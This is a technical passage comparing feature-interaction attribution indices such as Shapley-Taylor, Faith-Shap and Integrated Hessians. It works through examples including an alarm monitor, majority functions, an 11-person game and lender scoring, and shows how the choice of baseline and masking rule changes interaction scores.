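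However, Shapley-Taylor predicts alarms less accurately than Faith-Shap. When two signs are present, its scores add up to 1/3, while Faith-Shap's add up to 2/3. If the auditor rounds each input's sum to the nearest whole number, Faith-Shap gets all eight inputs right and Shapley-Taylor misses all three two-sign alarms. This is less surprising given that the monitor can be built by counting the signs and comparing the count with a threshold, because the counting step is additive.

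The Integrated Hessians scores also depend on the model's outputs for inputs between 0 and 1. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The cubic −s³/3 + 3s²/2 − 7s/6 has the same eight on-off outputs as the multilinear form, but Integrated Hessians gives 1/6 to each sign and 1/6 to each pair, so half of the output goes to interactions, compared with a sixth for the multilinear form.

The high single-sign scores can also arise without gradients. Recursive Shapley, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe, applies the Shapley value twice, just as Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients twice. It uses only the eight on-off outputs and gives the same 5/18 and 1/18.

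### A bonus for having all three features

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare indices on the function

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃.

With c = 12, the output is 0 with no features, 1 with one, 2 with two and 15 with all three, so adding a feature always raises it. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect each feature to score 1 and the three pairs to share c equally. Shapley-Taylor does this, giving each feature 1 and each pair 12/3 = 4.

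Faith-Shap gives each pair 12/2 = 6 and each feature 1 − 12/6 = −1. Integrated Hessians gives each feature 1 + 12/9 = 7/3 and each pair 12 × 2/9 = 8/3. Each of the three sets of scores adds up to 15. If the features were facts in a loan file, an auditor who read Faith-Shap's main effects literally would report that each fact counted against the applicant. But adding a fact never lowers the applicant's score.

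Dhamdhere and colleagues aimed the example at the Shapley interaction index, which gives each pair c/2. To restore efficiency, they apply the same correction as n-Shapley values:

(1 + c/3) − ½ × (c/2 + c/2) = 1 − c/6.

Their paper gives this result as 1 − c/3, but with that value the scores would not add up to 3 + c. The main effect therefore turns negative when c exceeds 6, not 3. Their objection still holds, since the main effect is −1 at c = 12. It also applies to Faith-Shap, which always agrees with this corrected index when a model has three features and the maximum order is 2.

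The defence of −1 is that Faith-Shap's scores are coefficients in a best fit, not effects that anyone could observe by adding a feature. The fit is better, as the sums of scores on partly masked inputs show:

| | One feature present | Two features present | Total squared error over the six partial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | 1 | 2 | |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 6 | 48 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 4 | 24 |
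| Integrated Hessians | 2.33 | 7.33 | 91 |

Faith-Shap's error is half of Shapley-Taylor's, both here and for the alarm rule (2/3 against 4/3), because in both models the indices disagree only about the triple. But this accuracy doesn't help explain to an applicant how a single fact affected the result.

### Majority functions

The alarm rule is the smallest interesting case of a majority function, which outputs 1 when at least half of n features are present. Dhamdhere and colleagues use majority functions as their second argument against the Shapley interaction index. With a maximum order of 2, Shapley-Taylor gives every single feature 0 and every pair 2/(n(n − 1)). They find this reasonable because a majority depends entirely on interaction between features.

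The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair of features in the majority model. A pair's discrete derivative is +1 when the other features present are two short of a majority, −1 when they are one short, and 0 otherwise. The +1 and −1 cancel because the index gives the same total weight to each possible number of other features present.

Some larger groups do get scores, and these grow quickly. For three features, the triple scores −2. Summed over all groups of every size, the Shapley interaction scores come to:

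| Features | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | −1 | 7 | −33 | 191 |

The output to be explained is 1 in every case. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the total diverges and that its sign alternates for no intuitive reason. They also say that, for a function of a given size, all scores for groups of two or more have the same sign. Apart from zeros, this holds for the four sizes in the table, but not for a function of four features, where each triple scores −½ and the group of all four scores +3.

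This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Shapley interaction index, because it sets that index's scores for groups of every size against Shapley-Taylor scores that stop at pairs. If the Shapley interaction index also stops at pairs, it gives 1/9 to each of the nine features and 0 to each pair, for a total of 1. If Shapley-Taylor goes up to groups of nine, it gives −5 to each group of six, 15 to each group of seven, −35 to each group of eight and 70 to the group of nine. These large alternating numbers come from the majority function itself, and efficiency only ensures that all the scores add up to the right total.

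Like the Shapley interaction index, Faith-Shap can give every pair a score of 0. It does so for any odd number of features, because it weights contexts symmetrically around the input with half its features present. Each feature then gets 1/n. With five of nine features present, the true output is 1, but Faith-Shap's scores add up to 0.56 and Shapley-Taylor's to 0.28. An auditor who rounded the Shapley-Taylor sums would conclude that the model needs seven of the nine features to output 1.

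The choice of index can reverse the sign of an interaction. With five features, the Banzhaf interaction index, which Patel and colleagues favour, gives each triple a score of −½, the average of its discrete derivative over all contexts. Shapley-Taylor with a maximum order of 3 gives each triple +1/10, because all the single features and pairs score 0 and the scores of the ten triples must add up to the output of 1.

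### The 11-person game

Tsai and colleagues answer with a game that suits Faith-Shap. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair reduces it by p because the two may not cooperate. The payoff for a group S is therefore 0 if it has fewer than two members, and otherwise

|S| − p × |S|(|S| − 1)/2.

Tsai and colleagues argue that each person's score should be about 1 and each pair's about −p.

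With p = 0.2, the payoff rises from 1.8 for two people to 3 for five or six, then falls to 0 for all eleven. Shapley-Taylor gives every person a score of 0 because one person alone earns nothing. It also gives every pair a score of 0 because the 55 pairs equally share the full group's payoff of 0. An auditor would conclude from these scores that the people have no effect. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, which predicts a payoff of 2.86 for a group of five, close to the actual 3.

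With p = 0.1, the full group earns 5.5. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1, so people who get in each other's way appear to help each other. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0, and Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091.

These differences come entirely from the rule that the task needs two people. With nobody else present, the discrete derivative of a pair is 2 − p. With one other person present it is −1 − p, and in every larger context it is −p. The weights that Fumagalli and colleagues list for the three indices give the following shares for a pair among 11 features:

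| Index | Weight on the empty context | Weight on contexts with one other person | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 18.2% | 16.4% | −p + 0.2 |
| Shapley interaction | 10% | 10% | −p + 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 4.5% | 8.2% | −p + 0.009 |

The two-person rule changes the payoff of only the 11 one-member groups, out of 2,048 possible groups, but it raises every Shapley-Taylor pair score by 0.2. At p = 0.2, this increase exactly cancels the effect that Tsai and colleagues wanted to see.

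Faith-Shap does well by almost ignoring the rule, but as a result it gives 0.95 to a person who produces nothing alone. Tsai and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a score should reflect what a person adds to larger groups. However, if the auditor wants to know whether one feature can produce the output unaided, Shapley-Taylor's 0 is correct and Faith-Shap's 0.95 is badly wrong.

In their second game, 11 members of a family decide whether to run a wind turbine. Each turbine brings in 3 units, and the cost per turbine falls as the family builds more, so Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction. Faith-Shap gives each pair +0.07 and Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29. Again, the payoff for one person is an exception to the pattern for larger groups. A single member pays nothing, because the family already owns one turbine, and so earns 3, while two members together earn only about 1.8.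 Shapley-Taylor's negative sign is therefore a fair description of what happens near the baseline.

### Raising the maximum order

Allowing larger groups can sometimes settle these disputes. In their paper on *shapiq*, a software package that computes these indices, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) describe the maximum order as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. For the alarm rule, raising the order from 2 to 3 makes the efficient indices agree on 0, 1 and −2.

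In the 11-person game, it makes things worse. Tsai and colleagues describe the game as having no interactions above pairs, but the exception for a lone person creates them at every size. The Möbius coefficient is −3 for each triple, 4 for each group of four, −5 for each group of five, and so on down to −11 for the whole group. With p = 0.2, the score of a pair changes with the maximum order as follows:

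| Index | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| n-Shapley | −0.10 | 0.90 | 3.15 | 1.80 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.19 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 1.80 |

Faith-Shap's pair score changes sign between orders 3 and 4. The n-Shapley score falls to −0.35 at order 6 and returns to 3.15 at order 8 before it settles. At order 11, all three efficient indices give the pair +1.8. That score correctly describes two people who start a task that neither could do alone, but it is a poor guide to the other contexts. At this order, the auditor also has 2,047 scores to read.

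So a pair's score means little without the maximum order, and published comparisons sometimes go wrong by omitting it. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study a three-way XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of three features are on. Coin flips replace absent features, so the average output is ½ until all three features are known. They state that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of 0 and so erase the interaction.

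That is true only at a maximum order of 3, where nothing is lost, because the triple's score contains the whole effect of ½ (or −½, depending on the input). At a maximum order of 2, efficiency prevents the Shapley-Taylor scores from all being 0. Each pair's score has magnitude 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/4 under Faith-Shap.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can compute lower-order n-Shapley values from higher-order ones. The reverse is impossible in general, so it makes sense to store the highest-order values that the budget allows, even if the report shows only pairs.

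To check whether a low order is enough, Enouen and Liu suggest training a model without interactions. They argue that if it easily matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, SHAP scores are generally trustworthy on that dataset. The alarm rule shows that accuracy is the wrong thing to match. An additive model that gives each sign 1/3 and raises an alarm above ½ agrees with the monitor on all eight inputs. The auditor would be warned by comparing the additive model's numerical output before the cut-off, which doesn't match the monitor's.

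### Why each index suits its authors' example

The next table gives the score of a single feature, then that of a pair, at a maximum interaction order of 2. The expected scores are those described as reasonable in each example's source paper. Integrated Hessians uses the multilinear form throughout.

| Model | Expected | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features and a bonus of 12 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | −1, 6 | 2.33, 2.67 |
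| Majority of three | 0, 0.33 | 0, 0.33 | 0.33, 0 | 0.28, 0.06 |
| 11-person game, p = 0.2 | 1, −0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.95, −0.19 | 0.41, −0.08 |

Shapley-Taylor succeeds on the two examples from its own paper and fails on the one from Tsai and colleagues, while Faith-Shap does the reverse. These results are unsurprising because Shapley-Taylor puts every interaction above the maximum order into the largest groups it scores, so single features keep their Möbius coefficients. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose models where those coefficients look like the obvious answer. In the 11-person game, the pair scores absorb interactions of up to 11 people, which outweigh the −0.2.

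Faith-Shap chooses the scores that best fit the outputs, so large interactions affect the single-feature scores as well as the pair scores. This works when most outputs follow a simple pattern with a few exceptions, as in the 11-person game. When one large interaction dominates, the fit makes the pair scores too high and lowers the single-feature scores to compensate, which is why a helpful feature can score −1.

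The XOR example in the Integrated Hessians paper is an easier test, because the model has only two features and all the indices find a negative interaction. In the 11-person game, Integrated Hessians gets both signs right, but both scores are less than half the expected size because it assigns half of each pair's −0.2 to the main effects. For the same reason, each feature in the bonus example looks more than twice as important as it is alone.

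These examples show how each index behaves, but not which scores are correct, because only the outputs are known and the "right" scores depend on whether the goal is to describe behaviour near the baseline or across most contexts. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly suggest matching the method to the goal. They think an index like Shapley-Taylor may suit a search for strong interactions of one particular size, while an index that also gives smaller groups a share may suit an auditor interested in all sizes up to the maximum.

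Aghilar and colleagues give each pair separate synergy and redundancy scores, which are the largest positive and largest negative discrete derivatives over all contexts rather than an average. They measure the change in the model's error instead of its output, but for the alarm rule this makes no difference if the error is the squared distance from an alarm. The pair scores 1 for synergy and 1 for redundancy, which describes it much better than Faith-Shap's 0 or Shapley-Taylor's 1/3.

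With this approach, a few unusual contexts can determine both numbers. For the payoffs in the 11-person game, it would give 1.8 and 1.2, although the discrete derivative is −0.2 in 502 of the 512 contexts. For a model this small, an auditor can instead list the average discrete derivative for each number of other features present. In the 11-person game, the list is 1.8, then −1.2, then −0.2 eight times. Each set-based pair score at order 2 is a weighted average of those ten numbers, so the list shows variation that any single score would hide.

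## How the baseline and the treatment of absent features change the scores

Most of the worked examples so far used a baseline of zeros. Real data seldom has such an obvious baseline, and changing it can alter an interaction score's size, its sign and which group of features receives it. The rule for filling in absent features matters just as much, because it determines the value function.

### One product, several baselines

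Suppose a lender scores applicants with the product x₁x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is repayment record, both scaled from 0 to 1. With baseline (b₁, b₂), the model outputs b₁b₂ when neither feature is present, x₁b₂ with only feature 1, b₁x₂ with only feature 2, and x₁x₂ with both. The discrete derivative is therefore

x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂).

With a maximum order of 2, all the set-based indices described earlier give the pair this score. Integrated Hessians gives it half as much. For an applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the scores are:

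| Baseline | Output at baseline | Möbius coefficients of {1}, {2} | Möbius coefficient of the pair | Integrated Hessians of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0, +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 |

The model outputs 0 at both baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the scores explain the same increase of 0.25 in both cases. However, the pair's interaction score is positive with baseline (0, 0) and negative with baseline (1, 0). It is negative with (1, 0) because improving the record from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the output at the applicant's income, compared with 0.5 at the higher reference income.

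For this model, the sign depends only on whether the two features differ from the baseline in the same direction. An auditor can remove that effect by dividing the discrete derivative by (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), which gives the average mixed second derivative between baseline and input. This average is 1 here for all three baselines. For other smooth models, it still depends on the baseline, which determines the region being averaged over. For categories such as occupation, the division is meaningless.

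The baseline also affects how much of a product counts as interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues show that the product x₁x₂ contributes b₂(x₁ − b₁) to the main effect of feature 1, so the pair gets everything only if the baseline values b₁ and b₂ are zero. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, use the model (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), which outputs 1 at the input (3, 4). With baseline (2, 3), the pair's Möbius coefficient is 1 and both features get 0. With baseline (1, 1), the pair gets 6 and the features get −4 and −3.

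### Features that equal their baseline value

If a feature already has its baseline value (x₁ = b₁), every group containing it gets an interaction score of zero, however strongly the model combines the features. Masking the feature changes nothing, so set-based indices treat it as a dummy. Integrated Hessians multiplies each of the feature's pair scores by x₁ − b₁, which is zero here.

Under the usual baseline of zeros, a feature with the value 0 gets no credit, as Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. This is a problem for binary features. Suppose a lender's data codes sex as 0 or 1 and the auditor's baseline is 0. Every applicant coded 0 will show no interaction between sex and income, even if the lender's model applies a different income rule to each sex. To test for that difference, the auditor has to use the opposite code as each applicant's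 baseline.

### Ways to make a feature absent

Using a fixed baseline is only one way to remove a feature. The main alternatives are:

| Rule | What stands in for an absent feature | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | One reference value, such as zero, the mean or the median | The choice is often arbitrary |
| Average over the data (marginal) | Values from many records, chosen without regard to the features that are present | Some of the combinations are impossible |
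| Conditional expectation | Values that tend to occur together with the features that are present | The scores mix the model with correlations in the data |
| Deletion or mask token | Nothing, or a special placeholder | The remaining input may take on a new meaning |
| Learned baseline | A fixed value that an optimisation procedure finds | The result depends on what the procedure optimises |

Replacing absent features with a fixed value takes the fewest model runs, one per masked input. However, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, so the choice of zero, mean or median can shift the whole explanation. Averaging over background records multiplies the number of runs. With 512 records, the number Fumagalli and colleagues used, the four outputs in a discrete derivative can take 2,048 runs. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) also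 describes drawing values evenly from a feature's whole range, which gives rare values as much influence as common ones.

Text and images need other rules for absent features. In the benchmarks for the *shapiq* package, Muschalik and colleagues replace missing words with a mask token and missing image regions with either a mask token or grey, depending on the model. Deleting a word can produce a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, as when "not bad" becomes "bad". A mask token keeps the word's position, but a model trained to fill in masked words may guess the word from its neighbours, which makes the result more like a conditional expectation.

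An input with all its features removed may not have a neutral score. In the film-review example of Fumagalli and colleagues, the baseline had a sentiment of about 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. The full sentence scored 0.81, so only the difference of 0.28 was left to divide among the sentence's words.

### Averaging over the data

For the lender that approves only when both features are present, the pair's score for an applicant at (1, 1) depends on the baseline. With baseline (0, 0), the pair scores 1. If the auditor instead averages over four equally likely baselines, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the average output is ¼ with neither feature set to the applicant's value, ½ with one and 1 with both. The pair then scores 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = ¼.

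The discrete derivative is linear in the outputs, so averaging the outputs over the baselines gives the same result as averaging the scores. Here the four scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, because three of the baselines share at least one value with the applicant. The approval rule is still pure interaction, but the pair score is ¼ because only one in four reference applicants lacks both requirements.

Correlations between the features also change the score, even though this rule ignores them when it fills in values. The pair scores ½ if half the reference applicants have both features and half have neither, but 0 if each applicant has exactly one. In all three populations, half the applicants have a steady income and half have a clean record, so reporting column averages wouldn't reveal the difference.

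### Conditional expectations

A conditional expectation fills in absent features with values that fit the ones present. This avoids impossible records, but it can create interactions that the model doesn't contain.

Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, and the two features are duplicates with mean zero. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 0 when neither feature is known. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output is 2 whether one or both are known. The pair's interaction score is therefore 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, even though the model only adds the features. If absent features are instead set to a fixed baseline of (0, 0), the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

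Fumagalli and colleagues derive the general formulas for normally distributed features. The next table shows what these formulas give for the input (1, 1) when each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The fixed baseline is the feature means.

| Correlation | x₁ + x₂: fixed, marginal, conditional | x₁x₂: fixed, marginal, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, −1 | 1, 1.5, 0.5 |
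| 0.9 | 0, 0, −1.8 | 1, 1.9, 0.1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, −2 | 1, 2, 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional rule gives a large interaction score for the model that adds and almost none for the model that multiplies. The contributions of additive and multiplicative terms can also cancel. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the conditional score at this input is 1 − 3ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at ρ = 1/3 an auditor would find no interaction even though the model multiplies its features. All three rules give the same score if the features are independent, the model is multilinear and the fixed baseline is the mean.

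Enouen and Liu distinguish synergistic from redundant interactions when inputs are correlated. The score of −2 for duplicated columns reflects redundancy, since the second column adds no information. But the scores do not distinguish redundancy in the data from redundancy in the model, such as a rule that approves when either feature is present.

Conditional scores can give a pair a nonzero interaction even when the model never uses one of its features. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider the model x₁ + x₃ with an extra column x₂ that always equals x₃. If all columns have mean zero and x₁ is independent of the others, then at (1, 1, 1) the expected output is 0 with neither feature 2 nor feature 3 known, 1 with either known and 1 with both. The pair {2, 3} therefore scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies to the value function, in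 which feature 2 isn't a dummy. Sivill and Flach respond by grouping features that interact in the model or in the data and scoring each group as a whole.

Researchers disagree about which rule to prefer. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal values for explaining the model ("true to the model") and conditional values for exploring relationships in the data ("true to the data"). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) prefers either one to a fixed baseline, and notes that conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies. An auditor might want to see those dependencies when looking for a column that stands in for a protected attribute.

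The conditional rule is a poor choice for claims about how a model combines features, because its pair scores can't separate the model's behavior from patterns in the data. It is also harder to apply, and Muschalik and colleagues report that no single way of estimating conditional distributions works best in every case. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) warns that conditional baselines can also distort the scores of influential features.

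### How much each index depends on the baseline

A pair's score also depends on the baseline values of features outside the pair. Take x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with baseline values of 0 for features 1 and 2 and b for feature 3. The discrete derivative of features 1 and 2 is b when feature 3 is absent and 1 when it is present. The indices weight these two contexts differently:

| Score of the pair {1, 2} | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
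|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Shapley-Taylor is the most sensitive to the baseline when the explanation also scores triples, because a pair's score is then its Möbius coefficient, which is b in this example. With 20 features, every pair score would depend on the baseline values of the other 18. If those values describe an implausible applicant, the scores show how the model treats that applicant. If the explanation stops at pairs, two thirds of the weight in this example is still on the context without feature 3.

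Faith-Shap fits all masked inputs and gives that context only half the weight, so moving b from 0 to 1 changes the score by 0.5. It is less sensitive to b than Shapley-Taylor here, but still quite sensitive. In larger models, every masked input except the full one contains some baseline values.

Integrated Hessians depends on the model's behaviour along the whole line from baseline to input, so changing the baseline changes which parts of the model it measures. In the earlier example x₁x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)⁴, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6) takes the line off the diagonal and lowers the pair's score at (1, 1) from +0.5 to −0.11. Both baseline values are still no higher than the input values, so the sign change comes from the model's behaviour along the new line, not from the direction of the comparison. The discrete derivative stays negative, moving from −1 to −0.50.

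When a single baseline is hard to choose, Janizek and colleagues average Integrated Hessians over several baselines from the training set.

### Masked inputs unlike the training data

With a fixed baseline or a marginal average, some masked inputs combine values that never occur together. For example, masking age might turn a 58-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment into a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model still produces an output, but it was not trained on inputs like this, so the output may not be sensible.

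For example, suppose two columns are always equal in the training data, and compare the models

x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)².

The plain sum and the other model agree on every real record. The interaction score at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) also depends on their outputs at the masked inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are impossible. The plain sum outputs 1 at both masked inputs, so the pair scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The other model outputs 6 at both, so the pair scores 2 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −10. The data give no reason to prefer either model, so an auditor could be reporting an accident of training as a strong interaction.

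Integrated Hessians has the same problem. Every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a possible record, but the method gives 0 for the sum and −5 for the other model because a mixed second derivative depends on the model's values just off that line. The conditional rule gives both models a score of −2, but as before, that score reflects the duplicated columns.

The −10 indicates a real risk if the lender's future applicants could have unequal values in the two columns. If the columns are copies by definition, the auditor can treat them as one feature and keep or replace them together. This removes the impossible inputs, but the columns no longer get separate scores.

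Tests that judge an explanation by deleting its top-scoring features have the same weakness. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that the model's output can drop in these tests solely because the masked inputs are unlike real ones. Developers can also exploit this difference to build models that mislead explanation methods by behaving one way on masked inputs and another way on real cases.

### Experiments on baseline sensitivity

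Most experiments on this question cover single-feature scores. Sarpong and Commey's survey describes work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline to a mean baseline could reverse the sign of most features' scores, for the same model and input. To compare rules for removing features, Fumagalli and colleagues drew four features with correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, generated outputs from 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ plus a little noise, and fitted a model of the same form. The fourth feature had no influence on the output, but at a correlation of 0.9 the conditional rule still gave it about the same individual effect as the other three. The fixed-baseline effects did not change with the correlation.

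Ren and colleagues compared Shapley values under different baselines on synthetic functions made of sums and products. They counted a score as correct if it was within 0.01 of the value derived from the function's formula. Scores were correct 83% of the time with a zero baseline and 73% with a mean baseline. One function included the term −1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94). When both features equaled 1, the score of feature 6 was −0.06 with the baseline that Ren and colleagues consider correct, +0.87 with zeros and +0.19 with means.

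The paper doesn't report interaction scores for this function, but they follow from the formula for a product. The pair {4, 6} scores −0.12 with the paper's preferred baseline, −1.98 with zeros and −0.50 with means. The score stays negative, but its size varies by a factor of almost 17, enough to move the pair from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) measures how well a compact approximation of the model recovers its exact pair scores. The experiment used 30 graphs of at most 20 nodes for each of three baselines: zeros, ones and the average of the nodes. It computed the exact scores by running the model on every masked input. The cosine similarity between estimated and exact pair scores, where 1 means the same pattern of scores, was about 0.87 with the average or zeros but 0.72 with ones. For single-feature scores, the similarity was at least 0.976 with every baseline.

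This is probably because the standard deviation of the model's outputs was about 6.5 with a baseline of ones, instead of 0.2. Switching baselines may therefore increase estimation errors as well as change the true scores, so an auditor has to measure the errors separately under each baseline.

Ren and colleagues also measured how much interaction remains in images after masking. They divided 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10 into grids and masked some cells at random. For each masked image, they added up the absolute Möbius coefficients, subtracted the total for white noise, and divided the result by the total for the original image. A low ratio means masking removed most interactions and created few new ones.

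| Images | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

On MNIST, a zero baseline left more interaction in the masked images than the originals had. Black patches can form new lines and edges, while blurring leaves some of the old content visible. The mean baseline was the best of the three simple rules on digits and the worst on photographs, so a rule's performance on one kind of image doesn't predict its performance on another. The learned baseline has an advantage in this comparison because Ren and colleagues designed it to reduce nearly the same quantity that the ratio measures. With only 20 images per dataset, small differences between the other columns mean little.

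Neither experiment counts how often the scores for the same feature pairs change sign or rank when the baseline changes. That comparison would take little compute for small tabular models. The benchmark collection in *shapiq* includes stored outputs under both marginal and conditional rules for ten combinations of dataset and model, with 8 to 14 features each.

### Learned baselines

Ren and colleagues assume that the right baseline gives the simplest explanation. If a model contains the product (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), setting x₁ to 2 or x₂ to 3 makes the product zero. Other values can leave it nonzero, and part of its effect then appears in the scores of smaller groups. They prove that m wrong baseline values can split one product into as many as 2ᵐ terms. Their method searches for baseline values that make the effects of small groups as weak as possible. Testing every group would take too long,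 so the method penalises the effects that features have when few others are present.

On 100 synthetic functions with known answers, the method found the right baseline value for about 98% of features. On a second set of functions from earlier research, it found the right value for between 87% and 92%, depending on the variant and the starting values. The test was lenient, since the right answer was always 0 or 1 and any value less than 0.5 away counted as correct. The second set also shows a limit of the idea, because Ren and colleagues could determine a baseline value for only 61 of its 92 inputs.

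The simplest explanation isn't always the one an auditor needs. XOR, in the form x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, equals ½ − 2(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). A baseline of (½, ½) therefore reduces it to a single interaction, which is −½ at the input (1, 1), with no main effects, but an on-off feature never has the value ½. For a single input, setting the baseline equal to the input trivially makes every interaction zero, so the procedure has to learn its baseline from many inputs.

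A larger worry is that the procedure looks for weak effects, while an auditor may be looking for strong ones. In the example with −1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94), the learned baseline makes the pair score −0.12 where zeros give −1.98. If features 4 and 6 were a forbidden combination, the auditor could easily overlook it. Learned baselines seem better suited to producing compact descriptions of a model than to showing that some combination is absent. (A study of legal decisions in a later section also uses one.)

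### Choosing and reporting a baseline

Averaging over many reference records avoids a single arbitrary choice and suits questions about how an applicant differs from a population. But scores with opposite signs can cancel. For the lender's product at (0.5, 0.5), the scores of +0.25 from (0, 0) and −0.25 from (1, 0) average to zero. An auditor who has already computed the score for each reference record can report the spread of the scores as well as their mean.

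Izzo and colleagues choose a baseline whose output lies exactly on the threshold between approval and rejection, so the scores explain why an applicant ended up on one side of it. Many inputs meet that condition, so they narrow the choice by setting every feature to the same percentile of its distribution, with the percentile reversed for features that lower the output. Deeper networks need several baselines of this kind, and the computation needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

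Tests of the idea used 100 synthetic datasets and records of credit card defaults, again with single-feature scores. When the most important features were removed and the model was retrained, random records from the data worked best as baselines in the synthetic test, and the threshold baseline worked best on the credit data. The credit result comes from a sample of about 300 of the 29,351 records. The model's confidence also fell steadily to zero as features were removed, partly because the fully masked input is on the threshold by construction.

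Baselines with the same output can still give different interaction scores. In the lender's model, the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) both gave an output of 0, but the pair's interaction scores differed in sign. The auditor has to choose the baseline's individual feature values as well as its output, and the best guide is the comparison that the audit is supposed to make.

A rejected applicant at (0.5, 0.5) might ask how they fell short of a fully qualified one. The natural baseline is then (1, 1), where the output is 1. Each shortfall alone lowers the output by 0.5, and both together lower it by 0.75, so the interaction of +0.25 means that the second shortfall lowers the output less than the first. With baseline (0, 0), the same score means that income and record add to the output only in combination. Readers can't tell which meaning applies if a report gives the score without the baseline.

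Sarpong and Commey argue that scores should depend on the baseline, and that this becomes a failure only if researchers don't disclose the baseline or present their scores as the only valid ones. Their checklist includes the baseline or reference distribution, the number of records drawn from it, the rule for absent features, and the path or sampling method. This is a sensible minimum, but an auditor, or the company under audit, could still try several baselines and publish the most convenient one. Fixing the baseline before computing any scores would prevent this.

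For interaction scores, that checklist should also include the output at the baseline, the features whose values equal their baseline values, and a repeat of the analysis with at least one other baseline that fits the question. If a pair's score keeps its sign and rough size, the auditor can claim an interaction relative to those baselines. If the sign changes, printing the four outputs behind each score helps explain why. For the lender's product, they are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25 from baseline (0, 0), and 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.25 from (1, 0), which shows that the disagreement comes from the reference income.

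## Experiments with planted interactions and tests of reconstruction

Nobody can list every output of a trained network with hundreds of inputs, so an auditor usually has no correct answers to check interaction scores against. Researchers use two kinds of test instead. In a planting test, they put known interactions into the data or the model and check whether an index detects them. In a reconstruction test, they add up the scores of the features present in a partly masked input and compare the total with the model's actual output.

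### The Integrated Hessians benchmarks

The best-known planting tests come from the Integrated Hessians papers of 2020 and 2021. Janizek and colleagues drew ten independent features from a standard normal distribution and picked 20 of the 45 possible pairs. They applied the same function to each pair and summed the results with random weights to produce a label, repeating this for five functions: the product, the maximum, the minimum, the cosine of the sum and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of the sum. A three-layer network learned to predict the label with a correlation above 0.99.

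Janizek and colleagues scored the methods with a version of "remove and retrain", a test that normally deletes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse a retrained model performs. Deleting features would have been misleading here because, in a function like x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, the only interaction is between features 3 and 4, but deleting features 1 and 2 hurts performance more. They instead multiplied the highest-ranked term in the label by random noise, retrained the network five times, and then repeated this for the next term. The error rises faster when a method ranks the terms better.

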